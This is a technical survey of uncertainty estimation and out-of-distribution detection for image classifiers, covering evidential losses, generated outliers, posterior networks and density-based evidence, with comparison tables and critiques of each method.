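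This reply answers the main objection because the target now depends on the data. It also avoids the argument about single labels, since the distilled network learns from whole sets of class probabilities. The method requires training up to 100 classifiers first, although predictions still take one pass. Unfamiliar inputs remain a weakness. The classifiers may disagree about them, but distillation uses only training inputs, so the final network has to extrapolate that disagreement.

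### Reinterpretations and new losses in 2025 and 2026

In *Generalized Evidential Deep Learning*, Liu, Gao and colleagues (2026) defend a revised version of the theory, in which evidential learning is a form of Bayesian updating that counts each label τ times instead of once. The resulting loss is the one above, with λ = 1/τ. They accept that the uncertainty does not vanish with unlimited data, and say that vacuity measures "distributional uncertainty", the spread of the class probabilities for a given network, rather than uncertainty about the network itself.

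As evidence, they show that vacuity rises and falls with mutual information and with the variance of the class probabilities, while ensemble disagreement changes differently as images become more corrupted. This agreement is expected, because their formulas make all three quantities roughly proportional to 1/S. The new name avoids falsely implying that more data will reduce vacuity, but adopting it means giving up the claim that vacuity measures ignorance in that sense. The user still chooses the value of vacuity through τ.

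Tang and colleagues designed their method to prevent runaway evidence. It extends the penalty of the 2018 loss to the true class, and it caps the evidence by computing it from the angle between an image's features and a learned prototype for each class. For networks trained on CIFAR-10, the method's AUROC for house numbers was 0.936, compared with 0.804 for the 2018 loss. For networks trained on microscope images of blood cells, its AUROC for abdominal scans was 0.775, compared with 0.153 for the 2018 loss, which usually treated the scans as more familiar than blood cells. Tang and colleagues suggest that medical images produce unusually large feature values, which an ordinary last layer turns into large amounts of evidence.

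These are useful improvements in detection, but they do not make the evidence depend on the amount of data. Extending the penalty to all classes turns the 2018 loss into exactly the squared-error loss that Shen and colleagues analysed, which has a fixed target. Tang and colleagues prove a bound that tightens with more examples, but it limits the average loss on new inputs and does not establish whether vacuity is correct.

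Yoon and Kim (2025), in *Uncertainty Estimation by Flexible Evidential Deep Learning*, replace the Dirichlet distribution itself. Their network predicts a mixture of K Dirichlet distributions, each with extra evidence for one class:

p_1 · Dir(α + τe_1) + … + p_K · Dir(α + τe_K)

Here the p_k are mixture weights, τ is an amount of evidence that the network also predicts, and e_k has a 1 for class k and 0 elsewhere. The mixture can have several peaks. For a handwritten digit that could be a 7 or a 9, it had one peak near each answer, while the ordinary version had a single overconfident peak. But the loss still uses one label per image, so by the same argument as for coins, the labels alone cannot determine whether two peaks or one broad peak is the right description.

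Yoon and Kim also repeated the test with training sets that grew from 500 to 50,000 CIFAR-10 images. Their network's average epistemic uncertainty on a fixed test set fell steadily, whereas the 2018 method showed no consistent trend. The critics asked for this behaviour, but the loss does not guarantee that the fall reflects knowledge. The loss has no penalty that pulls the prediction towards a flat distribution, and for unambiguous labels it is lowest when the predicted distribution has no width, however few examples there are. The fall may partly reflect sharper class probabilities on the test images, since their measure of epistemic uncertainty decreases when the mean prediction becomes more confident, even if the total evidence stays the same. Yoon and Kim acknowledge that their method still relies on external regularization to control epistemic uncertainty.

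## Training on generated unfamiliar examples

When an evidential network trains only on familiar inputs, the loss leaves its output on all other inputs undetermined. Prior networks deal with this by also training on unfamiliar images that someone picked by hand, and the results then depend on the choice. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2017), in *Training Confidence-calibrated Classifiers for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples*, show how much. They trained ordinary softmax classifiers with this loss:

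average over familiar images of −log p(y|x) + β · average over unfamiliar images of KL[ uniform ‖ p(y|x) ]

The second part is zero when the classifier gives every class the same probability, and β sets its weight. Researchers call the unfamiliar training examples outliers. A house-number classifier trained with CIFAR-10 photographs as outliers also detected two other collections of photographs, with AUROCs of almost 1. The reverse, a CIFAR-10 classifier trained with house numbers as outliers, failed. The table gives AUROCs for a CIFAR-10 classifier, with its top probability as the score.

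| Images to detect | Ordinary training | House numbers as outliers |
|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 0.466 | 0.999 |
| TinyImageNet | 0.396 | 0.318 |
| LSUN scenes | 0.407 | 0.348 |
| Random noise | 0.102 | 0.141 |

The ordinary classifier was unusually poor at this, but the pattern is clear. The classifier learned to recognize house numbers and became slightly worse at detecting other photographs. *BootOOD* (2025) says that coverage and mismatch with the task are general problems of outlier collections, and that accommodating many kinds of outliers can reduce the classifier's accuracy on its own classes.

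### A generator trained with the classifier

Lee and colleagues proposed generating outliers close to the training data instead. They based this on an experiment with two classes of points in a plane. With 100 outliers scattered over a square from −50 to 50 on each axis, the classifier remained overconfident around the classes. When the 100 outliers came from a square of −20 to 20, it was confident only near the classes and undecided everywhere else, including outside that square, where there were no outliers. They concluded that nearby outliers are more efficient and that their effect might spread outwards.

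To produce such outliers for images, they used a generative adversarial network (GAN). It consists of a generator, which turns random numbers into images, and a discriminator D, which estimates the probability that an image is real. Normally the generator learns to make images that the discriminator cannot tell from real ones. Lee and colleagues gave it a second goal:

generator's loss = average over generated images of log(1 − D(x)) + β · KL[ uniform ‖ p(y|x) ]

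The discriminator term is low for images that look like the training data, and the KL term is low for images to which the classifier assigns nearly equal class probabilities. Together they favour images at the edge of the training data. The classifier is then trained to assign nearly equal probabilities to the classes on these images. Training alternates between the networks.

Lee and colleagues set the threshold so that the classifier accepted 95% of familiar images. Their method raised the share of scene photographs it rejected from 14.0% to 39.1% when the familiar data was CIFAR-10, and from 46.3% to 98.9% when it was house numbers. But they chose β and other training settings using 1,000 images from each unfamiliar collection, so the method still relied on examples of what it had to detect.

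The design is also somewhat circular. The generator uses the classifier's uncertainty to find the edge of the data, but the training is meant to create that uncertainty. *Analysis of Confident-Classifiers for Out-of-distribution Detection* (2019) points out that Lee and colleagues had demonstrated their generator with a classifier already trained on outliers near the data. With joint training on two-dimensional data, the generated outliers left parts of the boundary uncovered, even after much tuning.

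### Perturbing each training image

GANs often produce too little variety, a problem known as mode collapse. To avoid it, Sensoy, Kaplan and colleagues (2020), in *Uncertainty-Aware Deep Classifiers using Generative Models*, make each outlier from a particular training image:

1. A variational autoencoder encodes the image x as a code z of 50 numbers.
2. A generator reads z and outputs a variance for each number. The program adds Gaussian noise ε with these variances to the code.
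3. The decoder turns z + ε into an image x̄.
4. One discriminator, D′, compares perturbed codes with real codes. Another, D, compares the decoded images with real images.

The generator maximizes the average of

log D′(z + ε) + log(1 − D(x̄))

The D′ term rewards codes that look normal, which keeps the noise small. D′ opposes the generator by training to maximize log D′(z) + log(1 − D′(z + ε)). The D term rewards images that are recognizably false, which should keep the noise from vanishing. D trains to maximize log D(x) + log(1 − D(x̄)), which agrees with the generator's objective.

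The D term may not always work as intended. *UQGAN* (Oberdiek, Fink and Rottmann, 2022) notes that variational autoencoders produce slightly blurry images. D could then recognize decoded images by their blur, even when no noise was added, and the classifier could learn to treat blur as a sign of unfamiliarity.

The classifier has one output f_k per class. Each output answers a separate yes-or-no question, and the main loss is

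L₁ = −Σ_k [ average over class k of log σ(f_k(x)) + average over outliers of log(1 − σ(f_k(x))) ]

where σ(f) = 1/(1 + exp(−f)) turns an output into a probability. The first average pushes f_k up on images of class k, and the second pushes it down on outliers. Let P_k and P_out be the densities of class k and of the outliers. At any one input, the loss is lowest when σ(f_k) = P_k/(P_k + P_out), which means that

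f_k(x) = log [ P_k(x) / P_out(x) ]

The evidence is the exponential of this output, e_k = P_k(x)/P_out(x), and the Dirichlet number is e_k + 1 as before. If an image's density is 50 times as high under class k as under the outlier distribution, it gets 50 units of evidence for that class. An image that looks like an outlier gets almost no evidence. Like other density ratios, this one doesn't depend on the choice of coordinates, and the network learns it without modelling either density.

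L₁ never shows the output for one class any examples of another. A second loss covers this:

L₂ = (1 − p̂_true) · KL[ Dir(α without the true class) ‖ Dir(1, …, 1) ]

It closely resembles the 2018 penalty on misleading evidence. The new weight, 1 − p̂_true, is the probability the network assigns to the wrong classes, so a confident correct answer receives almost no penalty.

A density ratio can differ between common and rare familiar inputs, unlike the fixed targets of other evidential losses. But it does not count training images, because ten times as many would leave both densities unchanged. The generator is trained to make outliers that are easy to tell from real images. If the two do not overlap at all, P_out is zero at every real image and the ideal evidence is infinite. The evidence the network gives then depends on L₂, other regularization and when training stops. When Oberdiek and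 colleagues trained the network on up to 200 classes, exploding evidence values caused numerical problems.

### Results on digits and photographs

Sensoy and colleagues used LeNet-5, a small network like the one in the 2018 experiments. Its accuracy was 99.3% on MNIST digits and 83% on five CIFAR-10 classes, the same as for the 2018 evidential network, so training on generated outliers did not visibly reduce accuracy. To test unfamiliar inputs, they gave the digit network the letters A to J from the notMNIST collection and the photograph network the other five CIFAR-10 classes. Both networks' predictions were highly uncertain. As in 2018, they plotted only the entropy of the class probabilities for these tests and gave no AUROC.

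They did report AUROCs in a comparison with anomaly detectors, using the first five classes of each dataset as familiar and the last five as unfamiliar. On digits, the AUROC was 0.965, against 0.966 for the method of Lee and colleagues. On CIFAR-10, it was 0.775, the highest in the comparison. The score was again entropy, which is also high for ambiguous familiar images. This matters on CIFAR-10 because the network misclassified 17% of the familiar photographs.

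These tests are small, with five familiar classes, tiny images and a network design from the 1990s. The results also did not replicate well. When Oberdiek and colleagues trained the same method on the same class splits, with a small ResNet for the photographs, it reached AUROCs of 0.889 on digits and 0.656 on CIFAR-10, compared with 0.928 and 0.645 for plain softmax confidence.

### How far the training reaches

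All these methods rely on an assumption stated explicitly in *Building robust classifiers through generation of confident out of distribution examples* (2018), that a network trained to be undecided on examples at the edge of the training data will also be undecided on every unfamiliar input. The loss does not guarantee this. L₁ weights each input in proportion to P_k + P_out, so it does not constrain the network's output where neither real nor generated examples fall.

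The two classes on the line show how much depends on the generator. Suppose that all the outliers for the right-hand class, centred at +2, lie on its inner side and follow a normal distribution centred at 0 with standard deviation 1. The exact log ratio is then 2x − 2. This gives 7.4 units of evidence at x = 2, but about 66 million at x = 10, because the outliers are even rarer there than the class. If the outliers instead surround the class, with centre +2 and standard deviation 2, the ratio is

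2 · exp(−3(x − 2)²/8)

and the evidence falls from 2 at the centre to less than one ten-billionth at x = 10. The class is the same in both cases, and so is the loss.

Even with well-placed outliers, the network has to extrapolate. In the second case, only about one outlier in 11,000 lies beyond 9.5. Far from the data, each output of a ReLU network changes at a constant rate along any straight line, as in the proof by Hein and colleagues. If the rate for any class is positive, the evidence for that class grows exponentially with distance. Outliers on that side make a negative rate more likely but don't guarantee it.

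Lee and colleagues' two-dimensional experiment supports the idea that uncertainty spreads outwards, but its outliers surrounded the data, which is much harder to arrange in the 3,072 dimensions of a small photograph. *Out-of-distribution Detection in Classifiers via Generation* (2019) tries to surround the data by perturbing every training example, both along the surface on which the data lie and away from it. In a low-dimensional example, the outliers along the surface formed a closed boundary. The paper acknowledges that coverage in the other directions is hard to visualize and offers only an argument that it should be good.

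### Distant outliers and separate classes

*Multidimensional Uncertainty-Aware Evidential Neural Networks* (2020) argues that a classifier needs distant outliers as well as near ones. It uses a Wasserstein GAN, whose training tracks the least effort needed to move the distribution of generated images onto that of real ones. Early in training the generated images are far from the real ones, and later they come closer. The classifier trains on the whole sequence with the loss

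squared-error loss of 2018 − β · average vacuity of the generated images

while the generator tries to make images that look real and have high vacuity. Training stops once the Wasserstein distance levels off, in case the classifier forgets the distant outliers. This extends the range of the outliers, but where they fall still depends on the path that the generator happens to take.

The reported results are nearly perfect. In a network trained on CIFAR-10, vacuity detected CIFAR-100 images with an AUROC of 0.995 and house numbers with 1.000, compared with 0.863 and 0.889 for softmax confidence. These results should be read with caution, because the training settings were partly chosen for good OOD detection and some of the rival networks seem to have trained badly. Sensoy and colleagues' 2020 network, trained on house numbers, scored between 0.50 and 0.54 on every test, even with random noise,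 while plain softmax scored about 0.95.

Oberdiek and colleagues improve coverage in a different way, by surrounding each class separately. Their generator receives a class label and produces codes, which an autoencoder turns into images that do not quite belong to that class. An extra loss spreads these codes in different directions around each training image. With equally common classes, the classifier's loss for an image x of class y is

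−log C_y(x) − λ/(K − 1) · Σ_(k≠y) log(1 − C_k(x)) − (1 − λ) · log(1 − C_y(x̃))

where C_k(x) is the estimated probability that x belongs to class k, and x̃ is a generated outlier for class y. The three terms teach the classifier to accept x as a member of its own class, to reject it from the others, and to reject the outlier from class y. An outlier for one class may be a normal member of another, so it trains only the output for its own class. The method gives two scores, the entropy of the class probabilities for overlap and a separate probability that the input belongs to none of the classes.

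The table shows AUROCs from the comparison. The column for separate classes averages 50 predictions made with dropout. The last column is for a classifier trained on real images from all the unfamiliar sources.

| Familiar classes | Unfamiliar images | Softmax | Joint GAN | Perturbed codes | Separate classes | Real outliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits 0–4 | Digits 5–9 | 0.928 | 0.953 | 0.889 | 0.955 | 0.998 |
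| Digits 0–4 | Letters | 0.916 | 0.946 | 0.993 | 0.967 | 0.998 |
| Five of CIFAR-10 | Other five | 0.645 | 0.656 | 0.656 | 0.713 | 0.732 |
| Five of CIFAR-10 | LSUN scenes | 0.728 | 0.753 | 0.758 | 0.825 | 0.983 |
| Five of CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 0.710 | 0.736 | 0.984 | 0.989 | 0.969 |
| Five of CIFAR-10 | Clothes | 0.739 | 0.745 | 0.724 | 0.848 | 0.979 |

Surrounding each class separately did best among the generated-outlier methods in every row except the letters. Some of the gain comes from dropout, which by itself raised an ordinary network's AUROC on clothes to 0.819. The method also improved accuracy on the five CIFAR-10 classes, from 82.4% for softmax to 87.3% without dropout and 90.3% with it.

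House numbers are the exception, since both methods that use an autoencoder did better than training on real outliers. This may be because autoencoders produce smooth images and house numbers are smooth too, so the generator's flaws would happen to match this test.

House numbers also dominate the overall scores. Oberdiek and colleagues report an overall AUROC of 0.950 for their method with dropout when 100 TinyImageNet classes are the familiar data. The method scored 0.994 on house numbers, which made up about half of the unfamiliar images, and 0.620 on the other 100 TinyImageNet classes. Oberdiek and colleagues warn that the method guarantees nothing about its uncertainties and that nobody should rely on them alone.

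### Outliers from diffusion models

Later work replaced the GAN with a text-to-image diffusion model, which can produce detailed and varied photographs. In *Dream the Impossible*, Du, Sun and colleagues (2023) first train an image encoder whose features match the diffusion model's representation of each class name. They pick training images whose features lie far from their neighbours, add noise to those features, and keep the results farthest from the training data. The diffusion model then generates an image from each of these noisy features instead of from a class name. For the class "hen", this should give images related to hens but not of hens. Finally, they train the classifier to separate real from generated images by their energy.

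*BOOD* (Liao, Yang and colleagues, 2025) chooses the features differently. It changes each training image's features in small steps that raise the classifier's loss, and counts the steps until the predicted class switches. It selects the features whose predicted class switches in the fewest steps, pushes them a little further, and uses the diffusion model to generate images from them. The table gives average AUROCs from the paper's comparison, with accuracy on the familiar classes in brackets. ImageNet-100 has 100 ImageNet classes.

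| Outliers in training | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None, softmax confidence | 0.765 (79.0%) | 0.900 (87.6%) |
| None, best other method | 0.863 (76.3%) | 0.916 (87.6%) |
| GAN images | 0.692 (70.1%) | 0.670 (79.5%) |
| Features from the tails of class Gaussians | 0.795 (78.6%) | 0.900 (87.5%) |
| Diffusion images from sparse regions | 0.902 (78.9%) | 0.920 (87.5%) |
| Diffusion images from across class boundaries | 0.974 (78.0%) | 0.924 (87.9%) |

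Training with GAN outliers made both detection and accuracy worse than training with no outliers. The diffusion images helped a great deal on CIFAR-100, but on the larger photographs of ImageNet-100, the better of the two diffusion methods beat the best method without outliers by only 0.008. The method in the fourth row generates features instead of images. *Geometrically Constrained Outlier Synthesis* (2026), which builds on that approach, describes its loss as ordinary binary classification of energies, with real features as one class and generated features as the other.

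A point that crosses a class boundary does not always become unfamiliar. On the line, a point that starts in the right-hand class and moves just past 0 lands where the left-hand class is common. Training on such points would teach the classifier to treat ambiguous inputs as unfamiliar, and no outlier would land near 10. The good results on CIFAR-100 suggest that the space between classes is emptier in image features than on the line. *GOOD* (2025) is also designed to produce outliers near the decision boundary, but it steers the diffusion model during generation. Finding outliers that are both diverse and representative remains a key challenge, according to *Outlier Synthesis via Hamiltonian Monte Carlo for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025).

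Du and colleagues describe their method as needing only the familiar images and their class names, but it also relies on Stable Diffusion, a diffusion model trained on 5 billion captioned images from the web. The model learned about the rest of the visual world from those images, so the method replaces a chosen outlier collection with the model's much larger training set. That may explain much of the method's advantage over GANs trained only on the familiar data.

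For text, *Out-of-Distribution Detection using Synthetic Data Generation* (2025) finds that training on synthetic outliers sometimes generalizes better than training on real ones and sometimes worse, and that more varied training data narrows the gap.

*Out-of-Distribution Object Detection in Street Scenes via Synthetic Outlier Exposure* (2026) is the most direct recent test of whether the effect spreads. The method paints generated objects of 90 kinds into street photographs and trains a detector to mark them as unfamiliar. Only 20 of the 90 kinds occur in the test sets, and the detector also found objects of kinds it had never trained on. This suggests that the effect spreads to some extent from one kind of object to another, at least within street scenes. A more varied list of objects helped, but training with only a quarter of the painted objects gave most of the improvement. The painting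 also altered familiar objects nearby, so the method restores them. Otherwise, the detector would have learned to mark those as unfamiliar too.

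## Evidence counts taken from feature density

*Posterior Network* (Charpentier, Zügner and Günnemann, 2020) introduces a method that needs no outliers in training. The method treats evidence as a literal count and computes that count from a density model of the network's features.

### From density to counts

For each input x, the posterior network works as follows:

1. An encoder network turns x into a short list of features h, by default six numbers.
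2. For each class k, a small normalizing flow computes the density p(h|k).
3. The evidence for class k is e_k = N_k · p(h|k), where N_k is the number of training examples in that class.
4. A flat prior adds 1, so the Dirichlet number is α_k = 1 + e_k.

The encoder and the flows train together. The flows have only 80 parameters per class, whereas one of the encoders has 138 million. Modeling the density of a few features that matter for the classification should also avoid the failures of density models on raw images.

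Each density integrates to 1, so the evidence for class k integrates to N_k over the whole feature space, and the evidence for all classes integrates to the size of the training set. Because this total is fixed, unlike in an ordinary evidential network, evidence that is high around the training examples has to be low almost everywhere else.

For example, suppose the two classes on the line have 500 training points each, and x is the only feature.

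| Input x | Evidence (left, right) | Vacuity | Mean probability of the right-hand class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (27, 27) | 0.04 | 0.5 |
| 2 | (0.07, 199.5) | 0.01 | 0.995 |
| 10 | practically (0, 0) | 1 | 0.5 |

The evidence conflicts at 0, strongly favors one class at 2, and is absent at 10. Doubling the number of training points would double every count, so vacuity would fall as data accumulate.

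### Counts that depend on the units

If we record x in units ten times smaller, every density and every count falls tenfold. At the point that was x = 2, the evidence becomes (0.007, 19.9), the vacuity rises from 0.01 to 0.09, and the probability of the right-hand class falls from 0.995 to 0.954, although the data are the same. In units ten times larger, the evidence at that point would be 1,995, almost twice the number of training points.

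Each count therefore approximates the number of training examples in a window one unit wide, and is not a true frequency. On the line, about 191 right-hand points lie between 1.5 and 2.5, which is close to the count of 199.5, but changing the unit changes the width of the window and so the count. With six features, a tenfold change in every unit changes the counts by a factor of a million.

In a posterior network, the encoder learns the features, so it has some control over their scale. A batch normalization layer after the encoder keeps the overall spread of each feature roughly constant, but the encoder can still squeeze each class into a tight cluster. This raises the evidence at the cluster's centre, because the budget limits the total evidence over the feature space but not the evidence at any one point. For example, squeezing the right-hand class on the line to a standard deviation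 of 0.01 would raise the evidence at its centre from 199.5 to about 19,950.

Training raises that height. The loss is the average of −log p for the true class, minus 10⁻⁵ times the entropy of the Dirichlet distribution. Shen and colleagues include it among the losses with a fixed target. At that weight, the target is 100,000 units of evidence for every training input, more than the number of training images in any of Charpentier and colleagues' experiments. The evidence a familiar input actually gets depends on how tightly the encoder and the flows can concentrate each class.

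### Results of the posterior network

Charpentier and colleagues measured detection by the area under the precision–recall curve, in percent. Precision is the share of accepted inputs that are familiar, and recall is the share of familiar inputs that the detector accepts. A perfect score is 100, but the score for guessing depends on the share of familiar inputs in the test.

On Sensorless Drive, a collection of electric current measurements from motors, they withheld two of the 11 classes from training. The posterior network detected the withheld classes with a score of 88.7, compared with 50.6 for an ensemble of ten networks and 40.6 for a network with dropout. Its accuracy on the other classes was 98.0%, slightly below the ensemble's 99.4%. A version with a more flexible type of flow reached 99.5% and detected the withheld classes equally well. They also removed or changed parts of the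 method:

| Version | Accuracy | Detection of withheld classes |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 98.0% | 88.7 |
| Ordinary classification loss | 96.6% | 82.6 |
| Flows fitted to a finished encoder | 98.4% | 71.8 |
| The same, without batch normalization | 15.1% | 56.7 |
| No flows | 55.4% | 31.2 |

The last row is weak evidence about density, because that network could barely classify. The comparison is cleaner on a second dataset, of image patches described by 18 numbers, where removing the flows lowered accuracy only from 96.5% to 93.1% but lowered detection of the withheld class, sky, from 98.1 to 35.5. The type of density model also matters. With mixtures of Gaussians instead of flows, detection on Sensorless Drive was only 61 to 72.

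When trained on digits, the posterior network scored 94.6 for Japanese characters and 97.2 for clothes. A prior network that was trained with pictures of clothes as its unfamiliar examples scored 78.1 for Japanese characters and 100 for clothes.

Detection was harder with photographs. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar data, the posterior network detected house numbers with a score of 77.7, against 53.6 for dropout. When the researchers left the house numbers' pixel values between 0 and 255 instead of scaling them to between 0 and 1, the scores were 99.3 and 53.7 respectively. With all four encoders compared, the highest class probability detected ordinary house numbers better than the total evidence did (79.9 against 72.3 with a ResNet). The class probabilities also reflect the evidence, since the flat prior pulls them towards equality when evidence is scarce. Still, one would expect the total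 to do at least as well if it were the better measure of ignorance.

Charpentier and colleagues also applied 15 kinds of corruption to CIFAR-10 images at five levels of severity. The average total evidence fell as the corruption grew more severe, and fell more than for any other method. The other methods' confidence hardly changed even as they made more mistakes. This is the right direction for evidence to move, but it does not establish that confidence matches accuracy at each level, a question covered in a later section.

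### One density for all classes

The natural posterior network, published in 2021 by Charpentier and other colleagues, separates the density from the classification. As Yoon and Kim (2024), in *Uncertainty Estimation by Density Aware Evidential Deep Learning*, summarize it, the Dirichlet numbers are

α_k = 1 + N_H · p(h) · p(k|h)

Here p(h) is a single density for all classes, and p(k|h) comes from a classifier. The user sets the budget N_H, and so chooses the scale of the evidence. If N_H equals the size of the training set and both estimates are exact, Bayes' rule gives the same count as before.

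Deep deterministic uncertainty, a method by Jishnu Mukhoti and colleagues, applies Gaussian discriminant analysis to the features of a trained network instead of to pixels. It uses the resulting density p(h) as the score, without counts. This adds almost no computation to training.

Shen and colleagues independently tested both posterior networks. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar data, the original version detected house numbers with an AUROC of 0.944 or 0.955, depending on how they measured the spread of the Dirichlet distribution. The natural version reached only 0.670 with one measure and 0.178 with the other, so under the second measure it usually ranked house numbers as more familiar than CIFAR-10 images. Belief matching, which has no density model, did better than both networks in the same comparison.

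### Feature collapse

To find out why, Shen and colleagues trained a posterior network with only two features, so that they could plot them. The flow correctly assigned high uncertainty to the empty parts of the plot. But the encoder had placed unfamiliar images in the same region as familiar ones, where the density was high. This is called feature collapse, and no density model can correct it afterwards, because the encoder has already discarded the information that distinguished the images.

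Training a classifier encourages it to ignore differences between inputs that do not help separate the classes. Suppose that two classes of points in a plane differ only in their horizontal position, and that all the training points have a height near zero. A network can separate the classes perfectly while ignoring height. A point 1,000 units above the right-hand class then has the same features as points in that class, so it gets the same evidence. The posterior network's budget does not prevent this, because the budget limits evidence over the feature space, and the encoder can map an unlimited range of inputs to one densely populated spot in that space.

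Several methods therefore limit how much the encoder can change the distances between inputs. Spectral normalization divides each layer's weights by the largest factor by which the layer can stretch a vector, so the network cannot move two inputs further apart than they were. This keeps tiny, meaningless changes in an image from causing large changes in its features. It does not prevent collapse by itself, because a network that sends every input to a single point also satisfies the constraint.

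Residual networks can supply a lower limit. Each of their blocks adds a correction g(x) to its input x. If g changes by at most a times the change in its input, then L blocks keep the distance between two inputs within these limits:

(1 − a)^L · original distance ≤ feature distance ≤ (1 + a)^L · original distance

With a = 0.5 and ten blocks, distances can shrink to about a thousandth of their original size or grow 58-fold. With a = 1, the lower limit is zero. The limits also assume that the network never reduces the number of dimensions, but image classifiers normally do. Any continuous function that turns the 3,072 numbers of a small photograph into 640 features must give some different images the same features. The constraints can make collapse less likely for the images that matter, but they cannot rule it out.

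### Scaling the logits by density

Yoon and Kim combine spectral normalization and the Gaussian density with an evidential network. They train with the 2018 loss but set α_k = exp(z_k) without adding 1, which makes the mean class probabilities those of softmax. At prediction time, the density scales the logits:

s(x) = (log p(h) − lowest) / (highest − lowest), cut off at 0 and 1

α_k = exp(s(x) · z_k)

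"Lowest" and "highest" refer to the log densities of the training examples. For the logits (5, 0, 0), the Dirichlet parameters are (148, 1, 1) at s = 1, (12, 1, 1) at s = 0.5 and (1, 1, 1) at s = 0. An input with a lower density than every training example has s = 0, so it always gets a flat distribution.

A change of units does not affect s, because it adds the same constant to every log density and the constant cancels. However, s is no longer a count, so twice as much data would not double the evidence. A single odd training example can also set the lowest value and so change s for every input. With 1,000 points on the line, s would typically be about 1 at x = 2, about 0.7 at x = 0 and 0 at x = 10.

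Yoon and Kim prove that the method's uncertainty grows with the average distance to the training data, but they assume that s always falls as this distance grows. This assumption fails on the line, where the average distance to a training point is 2.0 at x = 0 and 2.4 at x = 2, yet the density is almost four times as high at x = 2. Their extension of the proof from features to inputs requires a residual network, but their photograph experiments used VGG-16, which is not one.

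The experimental results were good. The table compares three methods on CIFAR-10, again using the area under the precision–recall curve to measure detection. The figures for the other two methods come from earlier papers that used the same type of network.

| Method | Accuracy | House numbers | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidential loss of 2018 | 83.6% | 79.1 | 84.2 |
| Posterior network | 84.9% | 77.7 | 82.1 |
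| Density-aware | 91.1% | 85.5 | 88.2 |

The exponential form alone raised accuracy but left detection about the same, and adding the density improved detection. The gain was smaller in distinguishing corrupted CIFAR-10 images from clean ones. Over 19 kinds of corruption, the density-based method scored 57.9 at the mildest level and 77.7 at the strongest, compared with 56.4 and 75.0 for plain softmax confidence. The 2018 evidential method was worse than softmax at every level.

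### Density-informed counts

Carlotti, Gligić and Farahi (2026), in *Density-Informed Pseudo-Counts for Calibrated Evidential Deep Learning*, return to counts. To choose the total evidence on principle instead of leaving it to the user, they consider a small neighbourhood of x. In a training set of n examples, they expect about n · p(x) to fall there, and a share p(k|x) of these to belong to class k. This gives

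α_k = 1 + n · p(x) · p(k|x)

The expected number depends on the volume of the neighbourhood, which the formula leaves out, so the result again depends on the units. On the line, the formula gives exactly the same counts as the posterior network, but the density model and the classifier are trained separately, so the classifier can be of any kind, even a random forest. Carlotti and colleagues prove that if both estimates approach their true values as n grows, the Dirichlet distribution narrows around the true class probabilities.

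Their experiments replace p(x) in n · p(x) with the exponential of a standardized log density, because log densities in many dimensions can lie below −1,000, and a computer rounds the exponential of such a number to zero. To standardize a log density, they subtract the average log density of the training examples and divide by the standard deviation. An image of average log density then gets n units of evidence. On CIFAR-10 that is 40,000, as if the whole training set were located at that one image. An image one standard deviation above average gets about 109,000. Standardizing removes the dependence on units, but it also removes the normalization that limited the total evidence. The evidence falls to 10, the weight of the flat prior for ten classes, only when the log density is 8.3 standard deviations below average.

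For CIFAR-10, Carlotti and colleagues trained a wide residual network with spectral normalization and fitted one Gaussian per class to its 640 features. They then left out one factor of the formula at a time. For house numbers, the Brier score in the table measures the distance from equal class probabilities, so a low value means the classifier gave all classes similar probabilities.

| Version | Accuracy | Brier, CIFAR-10 | AUROC, CIFAR-100 | AUROC, house numbers | Brier, house numbers |
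|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 95.0% | 0.098 | 0.900 | 0.969 | 0.103 |
| Without the classifier | 10.0% | 0.900 | 0.900 | 0.969 | 0.000 |
| Without the density | 95.0% | 0.083 | 0.504 | 0.501 | 0.641 |
| Without n | 95.0% | 0.765 | 0.900 | 0.969 | 0.000 |

The density alone detects unfamiliar images exactly as well as the full method, because the formula for total evidence always ranks inputs in the same order as the density. For detection, the method is therefore equivalent to deep deterministic uncertainty. Without the density, the AUROCs are near 0.5 because the formula gives every image the same total evidence. The ablation therefore does not test whether the classifier's own confidence could detect unfamiliar images.

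The Dirichlet distribution affects the class probabilities. Without n, a typical image has 1 unit of evidence against the prior's 10, so even a completely certain classifier gives its chosen class a probability of only 18%. Raising the multiplier on the evidence from 0.1 to 10 left the AUROCs unchanged, but it lowered the Brier score on CIFAR-10 from 0.115 to 0.092 and raised the score on house numbers from 0.060 to 0.199. Setting the scale of the evidence therefore still means choosing between confidence on familiar images and caution on unfamiliar ones.

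The next table compares the method with others on CIFAR-10. The revised evidential loss is a version from 2025.

| Method | Accuracy | AUROC, CIFAR-100 | AUROC, house numbers | Brier, house numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidential loss of 2018 | 75.4% | 0.759 | 0.752 | 0.049 |
| Revised evidential loss | 89.4% | 0.860 | 0.910 | 0.630 |
| Density-aware | 88.8% | 0.832 | 0.861 | 0.384 |
| Posterior network | 81.7% | 0.769 | 0.776 | 0.473 |
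| Dropout, 50 passes | 95.3% | 0.883 | 0.880 | 0.611 |
| Ensemble of five | 96.1% | 0.907 | 0.963 | 0.420 |
| Density-informed | 95.0% | 0.900 | 0.966 | 0.111 |

The density-informed method scores 0.966 on house numbers and the ensemble scores 0.963, a difference no larger than the variation between runs. The ensemble is slightly better on CIFAR-100 and in accuracy. But the density-informed method needs one network instead of five, and its class probabilities for house numbers are much closer to equal.

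The large lead over the other evidential methods is less convincing. The evidential baseline reached only 91.7% on MNIST, whereas Sensoy and colleagues reported 99.3% for the same loss and a similar small network. On CIFAR-10 its accuracy was 75.4%, with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points over four runs, while Shen and colleagues got 89.9%. Some runs probably failed to train, so beating this baseline is weak evidence for the value of density. The posterior network ran with its own, less accurate encoder, and its AUROC of 0.776 is far below the 0.944 to 0.955 that Shen and colleagues measured. Dropout and the ensemble used the same type of network as the new method and trained normally on the images, so they are the fairest comparison.

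Carlotti and colleagues also tested the method on digits and on spectra from a Chinese telescope survey. For the spectra, the familiar classes were galaxies and quasars, and the unfamiliar inputs were stars.

| Method | Accuracy, digits | AUROC, Japanese characters | Accuracy, spectra | AUROC, stars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidential loss of 2018 | 91.7% | 0.912 | 49.6% | 0.493 |
| Revised evidential loss | 99.4% | 0.991 | 77.1% | 0.596 |
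| Density-aware | 99.4% | 0.999 | 77.1% | 0.575 |
| Posterior network | 99.3% | 0.960 | 73.3% | 0.532 |
| Dropout, 50 passes | 99.4% | 0.980 | 58.5% | 0.497 |
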